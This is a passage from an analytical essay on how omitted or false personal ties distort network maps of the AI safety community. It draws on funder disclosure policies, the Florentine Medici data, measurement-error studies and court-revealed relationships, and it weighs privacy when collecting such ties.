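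Karnofsky disclosed much of this himself. He wrote on his blog that his wife owned equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic. When he was exploring work on AI safety standards, a reader publicly asked how he would handle the conflict of interest. Karnofsky answered that she had made a legally non-binding pledge to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity and had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. If he was unsure whether someone knew about the marriage, he regularly mentioned it at the start of a meeting. He also said he might only give advice, without formal powers, or might decide he could not work on standards at all.

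These statements are unusually detailed, and they come from one of the spouses, so they are better evidence than a press report. But they are scattered, and someone mapping the community would have to know about the marriage already to look for them. What Karnofsky said at the start of a meeting reached only the people in the room.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman reported the move the next month, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile but before any announcement from the company. A spokesperson confirmed that he was a "member of technical staff", reported to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. The reporters also mentioned his marriage, which his LinkedIn profile did not show.

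After the move, both spouses worked for the same organisation, so their marriage no longer appeared as a tie on the map of organisations. It remained on a map of people, as one of the ties among what Mathews and Goldman describe as three close family members with influential roles at the company. A map-maker has to decide whether to record two ties among the three, a marriage and a sibling tie, or to add a third between Karnofsky and Dario Amodei as brothers-in-law. The brothers-in-law would count as family under Form 990. But their relationship follows from the other two, and counting such ties would put every married person with siblings at the centre of a small cluster.

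### Why Open Philanthropy stopped publishing disclosures

In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped disclosing relationships in its public explanations of grants. It also removed most of the disclosures it had already published. In its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy says it did so because its views on what was important to share had changed and because some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of its staff and grantees.

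The privacy concern is serious. The OpenAI disclosure named Daniela Amodei, who was neither a grant-maker nor a recipient, because of her fiancé and her brother. She went on to hold a very public job, but most people in her position would not, and a page about a grant could remain the first thing strangers learned about them. Open Philanthropy also argues that ruling out every grant with a personal connection would make it miss some of its best opportunities, because its investigators often know the people in their fields.

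However, protecting privacy does not require withholding everything from the public. A funder could report that an investigator had a close friend or relative at a grantee without naming either person. Readers could not use such reports to map a tie between two particular people, but they could see how often such ties occur.

Open Philanthropy left a few disclosures online, including the one about OpenAI, where people had already discussed the relationship in public or where it was important to the basic case for the grant. Anyone who uses the remaining disclosures as a sample will therefore think personal ties were rarer and more consequential than they were.

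### How many grants had a disclosure

A snapshot from that month gives a rough idea of what the website used to contain. On 12 August 2017 a programmer who goes by riceissa (2017) posted a list of 202 Open Philanthropy grants from a database of donations, with marks beside the 26 (about 13%) that had a relationship disclosure. None of the grants from before August 2015 is marked, perhaps because Open Philanthropy had not yet begun making these disclosures. Without those earlier grants, the share is about 15%.

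A second file, which riceissa had posted the day before, contains 88 rows of disclosures, and matching them to grants gives the same total, 26. Open Philanthropy had filed six of the 26 under its programme on risks from advanced AI, so OpenAI was not the only case even within that programme.

The 88 rows are not a count of personal ties. Five of them concern the OpenAI grant, compared with the seven ties in the table above. The rows seem to include only ties to people on the funder's side, which would leave out ties such as the one between Daniela Amodei and her brother. Some disclosures at other organisations may also describe professional relationships, such as a past job.

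The figure of 26 is best treated as a minimum, because the compiler was an outsider who could record only what was on the website, and Open Philanthropy may have begun removing disclosures before the lists were complete. An unmarked grant is one for which the compiler found no disclosure, and it may still have involved a personal tie. The lists are still more useful than the current website for estimating how common disclosures were. A map-maker can cite the totals without republishing names that Open Philanthropy took down for privacy reasons.

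### The internal lists

Open Philanthropy kept collecting information about personal ties after it stopped publishing it. According to a public summary of its conflict of interest policy, many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. Each grant investigator has to keep a list, updated at least once a year, of relationships that might overlap with their work, including family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and people they have mentored.

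The legal team reviews these lists, consults the leadership and draws up a shorter list of "material conflicts", each with a required response. In mild cases the investigator tells the other people who approve the grant. In more serious ones an independent reviewer assesses the grant, or the investigator withdraws from the investigation. Staff face no penalty for disclosing too much, but failing to disclose a potential conflict may count as a performance issue. The organisation is now called Coefficient Giving, and its *Conflict of Interest Policy* opens with almost the same words about close personal ties.

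These lists probably contain the best existing data on personal ties between AI safety's largest funder and the people it supports. They cover friendship and mentoring, which no official form records, and staff have a strong incentive to make them complete.

Even so, a map built from these lists would be lopsided. Investigators report their own relationships, so the lists would show a friendship between an investigator and a grantee but not a marriage between two grantees. The funder would appear at the centre for the same reason it does on a map drawn from its grants database. The lists would also miss relationships an investigator sees as irrelevant to their portfolio and those that began after the last update.

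### A draft that set thresholds

The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grant-maker run by effective altruists, considered publishing much more. In 2020 it posted a draft policy for comment in *Request for Feedback*, with a rule for each kind of relationship between a fund member and an applicant.

| Relationship with the applicant | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Current partner, or former partner until less than a year ago | Grounds for recusal, meaning that the member does not vote |
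| Close family | Grounds for recusal |
| Substantial romantic relationship that ended more than a year ago | Public disclosure if the member does not recuse themselves and the fund makes the grant |
| Housemate | The same |
| Very close friend or partner who works for the applicant or receives money from them | The same |
| Close friend, with about four hours a month spent together | Disclosure but not recusal |
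| Ordinary friend | Neither |

Past or present collaboration also called for disclosure if the project had at least $10,000 at stake or took more than 50 hours. Looser considerations included large favours, old quarrels, and intense shared experiences such as long meditation retreats or taking drugs together.

Under the draft, the fund would generally not have published recusals or the conflicts behind them. The public record would therefore have shown a member who lived with a grantee and still voted, but not one who was married to a grantee and stepped aside. A network built from these disclosures would have included housemates and former partners but hardly any spouses or siblings.

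Some readers thought the rules were too lax. One argued that close friendship or active collaboration should require recusal, and ordinary friendship disclosure. The drafters replied that the fund's members worked part-time and that usually only one or two of them knew enough about a project to judge it. If those members withdrew, the others would either turn down good applications or take a colleague's word for them. The drafters preferred to disclose the connection and look for more outside references. Another reader answered that letting a conflicted member in effect make the decision would defeat the purpose of the policy.

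Readers also disagreed about whether Open Philanthropy was a good model. One said that its silence made them trust its grants less, because they had to assume that some decisions were biased. The same reader added that Open Philanthropy mainly advised a few wealthy people, who could presumably see private details, whereas the fund's many donors depended on what it published. This difference in donors is a good reason for the two organisations to have different policies, but neither funder was trying to help outsiders study the field.

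The strongest objections to the policy's detail were about how it would look to people who did not know the community. A cautious donor who read about drug use and partners' other partners might conclude that the fund was full of such relationships, when other institutions covered the same situations with a phrase like "important social relationships". Several readers suggested giving the public a general policy and putting the examples somewhere less prominent. One drafter resisted making the policy vague, saying that romantic relationships were behind more than half of the specific conflicts they had seen lead to abuses of power, and that in their experience general policies had done almost nothing about those cases.

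Another reader objected that precise thresholds make people reveal something even when they disclose nothing. If the policy requires members to disclose anyone they see for four hours a month, a member who doesn't disclose a friend is telling that friend, and everyone else, that the friendship falls below the line. This helps a network analyst, because under a vague policy a missing disclosure could mean no relationship, a weak one, or a strong one that somebody chose not to mention. But it also exposes how two people rate their friendship, which they may not have wanted to make public.

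## How missing personal ties change the results

One unrecorded relationship can change the rankings in a small map. In the nine-person example, the four employees of organisation A could reach the four employees of organisation B only through the funder, F. Suppose A2 and B2, neither of whom deals with the funder, are married to each other, and a map-maker working from grants and staff lists doesn't know it.

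Adding the marriage raises the number of ties from 14 to 15 and the density from 0.39 (14/36) to 0.42 (15/36). The centrality scores change much more.

| Node | Betweenness without the marriage | Betweenness with it | Eigenvector centrality without it | Eigenvector centrality with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (funder) | 16 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| A1 and B1 (the funder's contacts) | 15 each | 4 each | 1.00 | 0.89 |
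| A2 and B2 (the couple) | 0 | 9 each | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| The other four people | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The marriage shortens the path for most of the 16 pairs that used to rely on the funder. For example, A3 is four steps from B3 through the funder (A3–A1–F–B1–B3) but three through the couple (A3–A2–B2–B3).

The 16 pairs now divide like this:

- A1 and B1 still have their shortest path through the funder, which scores 1 for it.
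- Four pairs (A1 with B3 or B4, and B1 with A3 or A4) have two equally short paths, one through the funder and one through the couple. The funder scores half for each, or 2 in total.
- Ten pairs have their shortest path only through the marriage.
- A2 and B2 reach each other directly.

The funder's betweenness is therefore 3. Ten pairs rely on the marriage. A2 belongs to three of them and lies between the other seven, which gives A2 seven points. The four pairs with two paths add half a point each, so A2 scores 9, as does B2.

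A map that left out the marriage would slightly understate the network's density and overstate the funder's role as go-between by a factor of five. A reader could also wrongly conclude that the two organisations would lose contact if the funder withdrew, when the marriage would still connect all eight employees, directly or through others.

### Duplicates and bridges

The effect of a missing tie depends on which two people it joins. The table shows what happens to the funder if a different couple in the same network marries.

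| Who is married | Density | Funder's betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| A2 and A3, who are colleagues | 14/36 | 16 |
| The funder and A2 | 15/36 | 16 |
| A2 and B2 | 15/36 | 3 |
| A1 and B1, the funder's two contacts | 15/36 | 0 |

Leaving out a marriage between colleagues changes nothing unless the map gives ties different weights, because the map already shows a tie between them. A marriage between the funder and A2 adds a tie but no new route between A and B. The funder's score stays at 16, while A1's drops from 15 to 5 because A1 and A2 now share the role of contact. The personal ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed with its 2017 grant to OpenAI were mostly of this sort, since the grant already connected the two organisations.

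The last two marriages in the table connect groups that are otherwise linked only through the funder. They have the same effect on density as the marriage between the funder and A2, so a reader cannot tell from density whether a missing tie matters for brokerage.

Shared housing can have a larger effect because, as Kossinets points out, a map-maker who overlooks a setting where people meet usually loses a group of ties at once. If A2, A3, B2 and B3 share a house, they form six pairs. Two are already colleagues, and the other four are new ties between A and B. Density rises from 0.39 to 0.50, and the funder's betweenness falls from 16 to 1.4.

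### Florence with and without its marriages

Few real networks have good records of both marriages and business. The best-known exception comes from Renaissance Florence. In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) used a historian's detailed account of the city's elite families to study how the Medici family took control of the state in 1434. Most textbooks and software use a smaller set of 16 families from the same research. The Netzschleuder online catalogue entry *Padgett Florentine families* (2020) lists 15 business ties, such as loans and partnerships, and 20 marriage ties.

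Eight pairs of families had ties through both marriage and business, so counting marriages adds 12 pairs to the 15 business pairs, for a total of 27 out of a possible 120.

| | Business ties only | Business and marriage ties |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 15 | 27 |
| Density | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Families with no ties | 5 | 1 |
| Families in the largest component | 11 | 15 |
| Betweenness of the Medici | 24 | 43.3 |
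| Betweenness of the Barbadori | 25 | 16.6 |
| Betweenness of the Strozzi | 0 | 5.7 |

The five families with no business ties are the Acciaiuoli, Albizzi, Pucci, Ridolfi and Strozzi. All but the Pucci have marriage ties. Ten of the 12 new pairs include at least one of these families, so the marriages mostly connect families that looked isolated rather than add links between families that already had business ties.

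A map of business ties alone would badly mislead a political historian, because it would show the Albizzi and Strozzi families with no ties to anyone. Both belonged to the Medici's main opposition, a looser alliance of families whom Padgett and Ansell call the oligarchs. Rinaldo Albizzi was the alliance's titular leader, and the Strozzi were among its most eminent families.

The business map also wrongly ranks the Barbadori first. They score 25 because they alone connect the Medici and four Medici business partners to five other families. Adding marriages creates several routes around them, and their score falls by a third. For example, the Medici could reach the Guadagni through the Albizzi or the Tornabuoni.

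The Medici's score rises, whereas the funder's fell. Part of the increase comes from the larger number of connected families. The Medici were on 53% of the shortest paths between other families in the business network's main component (24 of 45 pairs), and on 48% with marriages included (43.3 of 91). Their share therefore changed little, while the Barbadori's dropped from 56% to 18%. Missing personal ties can exaggerate a go-between's importance if those ties go around the go-between, or hide it if the go-between is the one who has them.

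### What both kinds of tie revealed

The full study covered 92 families and nine kinds of relation. Padgett and Ansell first compared the two sides' wealth and found no significant difference. They then grouped families by their marriage and economic ties to others. One set of groups had regular access to the rest of the elite only through the Medici, and 93% of the families in it joined the Medici party. Of the other families that took a side, 82% joined the oligarchs.

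A map of only marriages or only business ties would have missed this pattern, because it would have left out half of the Medici party. Two large groups of supporters, mostly wealthy patricians, were connected to the Medici almost entirely through marriage. Other groups, mostly newly risen families, were connected only through business or personal loans.

Padgett and Ansell found that the Medici kept marriage and business ties almost entirely separate among their supporters, while leading oligarch families married into about 40% of the families they did business with. The 16-family set obscures this difference because three of the Medici's five business partners in it were also marriage partners. The set is good for practicing how to combine ties, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about how the Medici ran their party.

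The oligarchs had denser ties than the Medici's supporters, but they lost. When Rinaldo Albizzi called on the oligarchs' supporters to seize the city hall, only some came, and others drifted away after consulting one another. Padgett and Ansell argue that the oligarchs' many ties gave each family competing loyalties, while the Medici's supporters had hardly anyone else to follow. Finding extra personal ties within a group is therefore weak evidence that its members can act together.

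Florentine marriages also differed from modern ones because the heads of the two families arranged them, partly as political alliances. Each "family" in the study was a clan, typically of nine households. A marriage between two AI researchers does not ally their employers in this way. The Florentine data can show how omitting marriages from a map changes the scores, but the size of the effect in AI safety may be quite different.

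### Leaving out a whole kind of tie

Network researchers call a network with several kinds of tie "multiplex", and they call each kind a layer. *Missing data in multiplex networks* (Sharma, Magnani and Montesi, 2014) distinguishes two ways a boundary can hide a connection. A horizontal boundary leaves out the person who links two others. A vertical boundary keeps everyone but leaves out a layer, so two people who share a friend may look unconnected on a map that shows only work ties.

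One study tested the effect of missing ties among 61 employees of a university department, recording ties through work, lunch, leisure, Facebook and joint papers separately. Only 21 of the 620 ties were joint papers. Those 21 ties can involve at most 42 people, so a map based only on co-authorship would show at least 19 of the 61 employees with no ties.

Sharma and colleagues merged the layers into one network, then removed one layer at a time and recalculated two of the measures that Kossinets used.

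| Layer removed | Change in clustering | Change in average path length |
|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Leisure | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Facebook | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| Lunch | 11.0% | 2.7% |
| Work | 0.8% | 11.3% |

Removing the leisure layer, the closest measure of friendship in these data, made little difference. Removing the work layer as well changed path length by 14%, and removing more than two layers fragmented the network. A layer can seem dispensable only because other layers connect the same people. Maps of AI safety usually have one or two layers, so they have fewer layers to make up for a missing one than this department's network did.

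The department is also an easy case because everyone in it had the same employer, so personal ties between its members would often duplicate working ones. In AI safety, however, the ties of most interest run between organisations. The experiment did not measure betweenness, the score that a single tie bridging two groups can change most.

The overlap between layers gives some idea of how much a missing layer matters. Sharma and colleagues measure overlap by dividing the number of pairs tied in both layers by the number tied in at least one. In the department, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.34 across pairs of layers. For Florentine business and marriage it is 8/27, or 0.30, and for the marriage between A2 and B2 it is zero. Sharma and colleagues also simulated pairs of layers with 10,000 people each and overlaps from 0 to 100%. Missing ties generally distorted the merged network more when the overlap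 was low, though not consistently.

Exclusive relevance applies the same idea to one node, measuring the share of its contacts that it is tied to only through a given layer. For marriage in Florence, it is 4/4 for the Strozzi, 3/8 for the Medici and zero for the Barbadori, who had married only into families with whom they already did business. Adding marriages to the map therefore gave the Barbadori no new partners while their neighbours gained several, which helps to explain why the Barbadori lost ground.

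To calculate either figure for a map of AI safety, a researcher would need a sample of people whose personal ties are reasonably well known, and nobody has published such a sample.

### Why random errors are a poor guide

Most studies of missing ties delete ties at random. The standard one, *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data* (Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt, 2006), generated random networks of various sizes and densities, deleted or added people or ties, and checked how accurate the centrality scores remained. Accuracy fell smoothly as the errors increased, and to a similar degree for the different centrality measures.

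Even small amounts of missing data affected lists of the most central people. With 5% of the data missing, about three names on a top-ten list would be wrong. With 10% missing, only slightly more than half would be right. With 25% missing, most of the people listed would be fairly central but not in the true top ten.

Borgatti and colleagues concluded that analysts should be able to put confidence intervals around centrality scores, at least for random networks with random errors. The AI safety community is not a random network, and its missing personal ties are not random errors. A random network has no organisations, so it has few ties whose loss would separate one group from another.

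The nine-person network has 15 ties, including the marriage. Deleting one at random removes a tie between colleagues 12 times out of 15, which leaves the funder's betweenness between 2.5 and 4.3, close to its true value of 3. Deleting either of the funder's own ties lowers it to zero. Only one deletion in 15, the marriage, raises it to 16. A test that deletes ties at random would usually suggest that the funder's score was fairly reliable, but a map built from staff lists and grants always misses the marriage.

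Personal ties also cluster by place, because people befriend, date and live with those they meet, often in the same city or office. Ties within an office mostly duplicate working relationships. Ties between people at different organisations in the same city are more likely to connect otherwise separate groups. Leaving them out could make the San Francisco Bay Area look more divided than it is, while barely changing the map of a community of remote workers. An analyst comparing the two would then mistake the effect of missing data for a real difference in structure.

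Martin and Niemeyer simulated one kind of uneven loss, in which a tie is more likely to be missing if the people it joins have many ties. When 10% of ties were missing from their simplest random networks, this made little difference. At 30%, it damaged the centrality rankings more than an even loss did.

### Ties of the famous

Fame creates the opposite bias, since most reported relationships involve prominent people. Suppose A2 is married to B2 and A3 to B3, but only A2 and B2 are famous enough for a newspaper to mention their marriage. All four spouses should have a betweenness of about 3.7. If the map includes only the reported marriage, A2 and B2 score 9 each, while A3 and B3 score zero.

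Adding some personal ties can therefore replace one error with another. The original map wrongly showed the funder as the only go-between, and the corrected map makes the famous couple look more than twice as important as they are. The correction does bring the funder's score down from 16 to 3, closer to the true value of 1.7.

Even the Florentine records are uneven in this way. Padgett and Ansell counted 215 families in the political elite, but their historical source described a marriage or economic tie for only 92 of them. The source was a book about the two factions, so those 92 were disproportionately families that had taken sides. The politically neutral families may have had just as many marriages.

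### False and outdated ties

Looking harder for personal ties risks recording ties that do not exist, and a false bridge distorts the results as much as a missing one. If A2 and B2 have divorced and no longer speak, a map that keeps their marriage gives the funder a score of 3 when the correct score is 16.

False ties are also more likely than omitted ties to be bridges. In the original nine-person network, 12 of the 14 real ties are between colleagues, so omitting one at random is usually harmless. Of the 22 untied pairs, 16 are between someone in A and someone in B, and the other six pair the funder with a non-contact. All colleagues are already tied to one another, so any false tie between two employees would bridge the organisations and reduce the funder's score.

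Martin and Niemeyer tested the effect of false ties by generating random networks of 100 people, in which about a fifth of all pairs had a tie, and adding 10% more ties at random. The correlation between the true and measured betweenness rankings was 0.78, so about 89% of pairs of people stayed in the right order. Borgatti and colleagues found that sparse networks were less affected than dense ones by missing ties but more affected by added ones. A map of the whole AI safety field would be sparse, so it should be especially vulnerable to false ties.

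False ties are hard to avoid because so many pairs of people have no tie. A field of 1,100 people has 604,450 possible pairs. If everyone has ten ties, 5,500 pairs are tied and nearly 599,000 are not. A search for couples that wrongly flagged one in a thousand untied pairs would add about 600 false ties. Even if the field contained 100 real couples and the search found them all, about six in seven of its results would be wrong.

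Other false ties come from confusing people with one another. *Measurement error in network data* (Dan Wang, 2012) covers cases where an analyst merges two people into one node or splits one person into two. Someone who changes their surname after marrying can easily appear as two people on a map. Merging can do even more harm. If A3 and B3 had the same name and a map-maker treated them as one person, that person would appear to work for both organisations, and the funder's betweenness would drop from 16 to 0.5. Wang's simulations suggest that networks with tight clusters and a few very well-connected people are more sensitive to most kinds of error.

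Lucchese reported more encouraging results in a thesis at Leiden University, after introducing 15 kinds of data fault, including misspelled names and false connections, into six networks of companies with shared directors. Most of the faults left the networks very similar to the originals. But betweenness was far less resistant to the faults than degree, so the results are less reassuring for anyone looking for brokers.

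Many false ties are relationships that have ended. The marriages Padgett and Ansell studied took place from 1394 to 1434, while most of their economic data came from tax registers of 1427 and 1433. Treating all the marriages as current is defensible for ties between clans, which outlive any one couple. But a map of individuals that combined 40 years of relationships would link many people whose relationships had ended long ago.

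A relationship can also stop linking two organisations without ending, as Karnofsky's marriage did when he joined Anthropic. A map-maker who updates the marriage records but not the staff lists would still show such a marriage as a link between two organisations. The map-maker therefore needs start and end dates for both the relationship and the two people's jobs, and should include only ties that existed on the date the map describes. When an end date is unknown, the map-maker can calculate the scores with and without the tie to see how much they depend on it. If the end date of the marriage between A2 and B2 were unknown, the funder's betweenness would be either 3 or 16, and the map-maker would have to report both figures to be honest.

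## Finding personal ties accurately and lawfully

A map-maker who does not know whether A2 and B2 are still married can ask the couple or people who know them, or look for a public record. The results depend on what people remember, whether they are willing to talk, and whether a reporter or lawyer has taken an interest in the couple.

| Method | Ties it is good for finding | Whom it over-represents | How to check the result |
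|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Marriages and other settled ties that people accept as public | Staff of organisations that encourage disclosure | Look for a date and for confirmation from the other person |
| Confidential survey | Friendship, shared housing, unpaid advice | People who trust the researcher enough to reply | Compare both people's answers |
| Interview | How a tie began, changed or ended | The interviewer's own contacts | Ask for documents or dates |
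| Asking third parties | Ties of people who did not reply | Popular and prominent people | Ask how the informant knows, then ask the people concerned |
| Press reports | Ties among powerful people | Founders, executives and the very rich | Trace each article to its original source |
| Court records | Ties that somebody wanted to keep private | People caught up in lawsuits or failed companies | Separate sworn testimony from allegations |

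Voluntary disclosure is the least intrusive of these methods, but it can stop when an organisation changes its policy, as it did at Open Philanthropy. Surveys and interviews can reveal friendships and informal advice that no official form covers, if people remember them correctly.

### What people remember about their own contacts

In *The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (1984), Bernard, Killworth and colleagues reviewed studies that compared what people reported with what they had done, and concluded that about half of what informants report is probably wrong in some way.

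Some of the evidence came from seven experiments on communication that Bernard and Killworth had run, most of them with Lee Sailer. In one, deaf people in the Washington area who kept in touch by teletype ranked the other members of their group by how often they communicated with them. Twenty-five of them then logged their messages for three weeks. The person each contacted most was among the four they had ranked highest only 52% of the time. Other experiments covered amateur radio operators, an office, a university department, a student fraternity and an email network on which the computer recorded every message. Across all seven, people recalled or predicted less than half of their communications.

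People who routinely kept records of their contacts reported them no more accurately than people who did not, and asking about a more recent period made only a small difference. Age, sex and position in the group did not explain who was accurate, so an analyst cannot correct a survey by weighting answers by age or seniority. In *Informant Accuracy In Social Network Data V*, Bernard, Killworth and Sailer add that they could not predict which contacts an informant would forget or wrongly claim.

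Polgar and Hammer had better results when they watched 20 regular customers of a Manhattan doughnut shop. They found a correlation of 0.69 between the conversations they observed and those the customers reported.

These experiments measured how often people communicated over a few days or weeks. The findings matter most for friendship and informal advice, since people are unlikely to forget a spouse. The Long-Term Future Fund's draft policy defined a close friend partly by spending about four hours a month together, which is the kind of estimate the informants got wrong. Bernard and colleagues also found that asking people whom they liked got much the same answers as asking whom they talked to, so a survey that asks both questions may not yield two separate layers.

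People also tend to remember events as more recent than they were, so someone who moved out of a group house four years ago may say it was three. A map that relied on such answers would keep some ties for too long. Prompts help people remember a little more. In one set of health interviews, people failed to mention 84% of the clinic visits they had made for chronic conditions at least four months earlier, but only 66% when they had a checklist. A survey that lists names should likewise miss fewer contacts than one that asks people to recall names unaided, although it will miss anyone who isn't on the list.

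Requiring both people to report a tie guards against false ties but misses many real ones. If each of two friends has a 50% chance of reporting the friendship, independently of the other, requiring both reports will find 25% of friendships, while accepting either will find 75%. The stricter rule is still better for ties that a map-maker intends to publish, because both people have then chosen to mention them.

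### What people know about each other

Asking third parties can fill gaps where people do not reply. David Krackhardt developed a systematic version called cognitive social structures. *Uncovering the Hidden Structure of Platoons*, which applied it to army units, explains that each person reports their own ties and those among all the other members. The researcher gets a complete map of the group from each participant and can compare the maps.

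In the nine-person example, each participant would judge 36 pairs, for a total of 324 judgements. In the whole field, each would judge more than 600,000 pairs, so the method is practical only for a single organisation or house. It is hard even there. Steve Borgatti, whose research centre at the University of Kentucky used it at a maker of espresso machines, said that getting people to report on everybody else's relationships "isn't easy".

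People misperceive their own networks in consistent ways. In *Perceiving the political landscape*, Johnson and Orbach (2002) describe earlier findings that people tend to see themselves as more central than they are. Those findings came mostly from groups of fewer than 30, and Johnson and Orbach studied the question in a larger network of people involved in legislation. A funder's adviser who describes the AI safety community from memory may likewise place their own circle too near the center.

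Some people see networks more accurately than others. *Effects of Network Accuracy on Individuals' Perceived Power* (Kilduff and Krackhardt, 2010) examines whether this brings them influence. In the small firm Krackhardt studied, colleagues gave higher power ratings to people who knew who went to whom for advice, but knowing who was friends with whom was not associated with higher ratings. Senior people may therefore be good informants about advice, but their seniority is no reason to trust their accounts of friendships.

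Third parties also report public matters more accurately than private ones. Bernard and colleagues cite a study in rural Mexico in which community leaders agreed, correctly, on when their village got electricity but disagreed about how many people there usually ate eggs. Groups can know who their most popular members are even when individuals cannot recall their own contacts. Third-party reports are therefore probably most reliable about prominent people, whose ties are the easiest to find by other means.

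Agreement between informants is weaker evidence than it seems. In one experiment, people leaving restaurants agreed more about what the waiters had been wearing than about what the waitresses had been wearing, although none of the restaurants had any waiters. They had apparently relied on a shared idea of how waiters dress. Five people in AI safety might agree that two researchers are close friends because they have all seen the pair at the same office, or all heard it from one person.

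A follow-up experiment suggests a way to tell knowledge from assumption. People who had noticed that a lecture room's chalkboard was blue stuck to their answer when the experimenter challenged it, while most of those who had assumed it was green soon backed down. It would be wrong to press someone about a colleague's private life, but an interviewer can ask how they know about a tie. An answer like "she told me" gives the interviewer a lead to check with the person concerned. A tie should not go on the map if the only support for it is that "everyone knows".

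### Ties that emerged in court

Courts can uncover personal ties that surveys cannot, because they can compel testimony and the release of private messages. The best-documented personal tie in AI is outside effective altruism. Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist, began advising OpenAI without pay in 2016 and sat on its board from 2020 to 2023. She was also an executive at companies run by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the board in 2018. In 2021 she had twins with Musk.

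Almost nobody knew that Musk was the father of Zilis's twins. Gold reports in *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness* that Zilis had signed a confidentiality agreement and that even her own father did not know. Interviews with her colleagues at OpenAI would not have uncovered this.

A routine court filing revealed the tie between Musk and Zilis. In April 2022 they asked a Texas judge to change their twins' names, and Business Insider reported the petition that July. SABC News carried a report that also cited a summary of the court docket, which dated the petition to 25 April and the judge's order to 11 May. The docket summary was a useful check because it did not depend on Business Insider's account, as articles repeating the original story would have.

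Zilis told OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, only in July 2022, after a media outlet had told her it would run the story. Local News Matters (2026) reports this from her testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The board considered the matter and let her stay. Brockman testified that she had described the relationship as "platonic".

The trial also exposed how information had moved between Musk and OpenAI. In 2018, before she joined the board, Zilis texted Musk to ask whether to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing", and he said yes. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*, mentions the exchange without a date, just after describing how Musk began building a competitor in 2023, so a reader relying on that article alone could misdate the message by five years.

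Testimony needs checking too, because each side's lawyers emphasize what helps their case. Zilis said she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk once she was on the board, and that the relationship did not affect her conduct there. OpenAI alleged that she had known about Musk's plans for a competitor before they became public. Accounts of when the two were romantically involved also differ. A map-maker can avoid that question by recording only the undisputed fact that they have children together.

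Zilis's personal tie to Musk would hardly change the scores on a map that included jobs and board seats, because her work for him already connected him to OpenAI. But it was important enough that OpenAI's board discussed whether she could remain a member.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX exposed ties within effective altruism, which FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had helped to fund. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda Research, a trading firm he also founded, testified at his criminal trial in October 2023 that the two had dated on and off. Alameda had spent billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. News outlets had reported the relationship in November 2022, as the companies failed, and had described the Bahamas penthouse where the two lived with other senior staff. Some early coverage also included anonymous claims about other residents' relationships, and a map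 should leave those claims out.

Here too the personal ties mostly duplicated professional ones, since Bankman-Fried owned most of both companies. Both cases also involved billionaires, whose affairs attract far more attention from reporters and lawyers than an ordinary researcher's. Court records are therefore very poor evidence of how common such ties are in AI safety, though they are excellent evidence of particular ones.

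### Estimating the ties that nobody found

A map-maker who has two lists of personal ties can estimate how many are missing from both with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a confidential survey finds 60 ties and a search of public statements and press reports finds 40, with 20 ties on both lists. Together, the two lists contain 60 + 40 − 20 = 80 different ties.

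The survey found half of the ties in the public search, 20 of 40. If it also found half of all ties, and it found 60, there are 120 in total. The general formula is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 60 × 40 / 20 = 120. Of these, 80 are known, which leaves 40 unseen. With numbers this small, chance alone makes the result imprecise. A standard version of the formula for small samples gives a total of 118, with a 95% confidence interval of about 90 to 146.

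The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make a tie more likely to be on the other. That is unlikely to be true of personal ties. With almost any method, a marriage between two well-known executives is easier to find than a friendship between two junior researchers. Journalists also read public disclosures, so some ties pass directly from one source to another. Both problems make the overlap too large, and because the calculation divides by the overlap, the estimate comes out too low.

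The next table shows how large the error can be. It splits the same lists into ties that involve a prominent person and all other ties, and assumes that the lists are independent within each group.

| | Survey | Public search | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties of prominent people | 32 | 20 | 16 | 40 |
| Other ties | 28 | 20 | 4 | 140 |
| Sum | 60 | 40 | 20 | 180 |

The true total in this example is 180, so 100 ties are unseen instead of 40. The survey found 80% of prominent people's ties but only 20% of the others, and the combined calculation did not account for this difference. It is therefore a sensible precaution to estimate separately for groups that are easy and hard to observe, though four shared ties are too few for a precise figure. Separate estimates also cannot count ties that had no chance of appearing in either source, such as a relationship that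 both people would conceal from a researcher and no newspaper would report.

Missed matches and false ties both push the estimate up. If the map-maker fails to recognise five of the 20 shared ties because someone changed their surname, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 160. False ties inflate the estimate because they rarely appear on both lists. If ten of the 40 ties in the public search were false and none of those ten appeared in the survey, the correct estimate would be 60 × 30 / 20 = 90. Both lists also have to cover the same people, kinds of tie and date.

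If the map-maker has removed false ties and matched names carefully, 120 is probably a minimum. The estimate counts ties but does not identify the people involved, so a map-maker can publish it as a warning about gaps in the data without searching for the missing couples.

### People who never agreed to be on the map

A survey of personal ties collects information about people who did not take part. If a researcher names a housemate, the survey records the housemate's address and domestic life without their consent. The survey cannot be anonymous, because the map-maker needs names to match one person's answers with another's. At a minimum, the map-maker should promise confidentiality, ask the other person before recording the tie under their name, and delete it if they refuse.

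Removing names from the finished map gives little protection in a small network. In the nine-person example, the funder is the only node with two ties, so anyone who knows that one of the nine is a funder can find the funder on an unlabelled map, and then easily find the funder's two contacts. If the map includes the marriage between A2 and B2, it shows that one of the three remaining people in organisation A has a personal tie to one of the three in B. A colleague who knows that only one of those three people in A is married can then identify that person as one of the couple.

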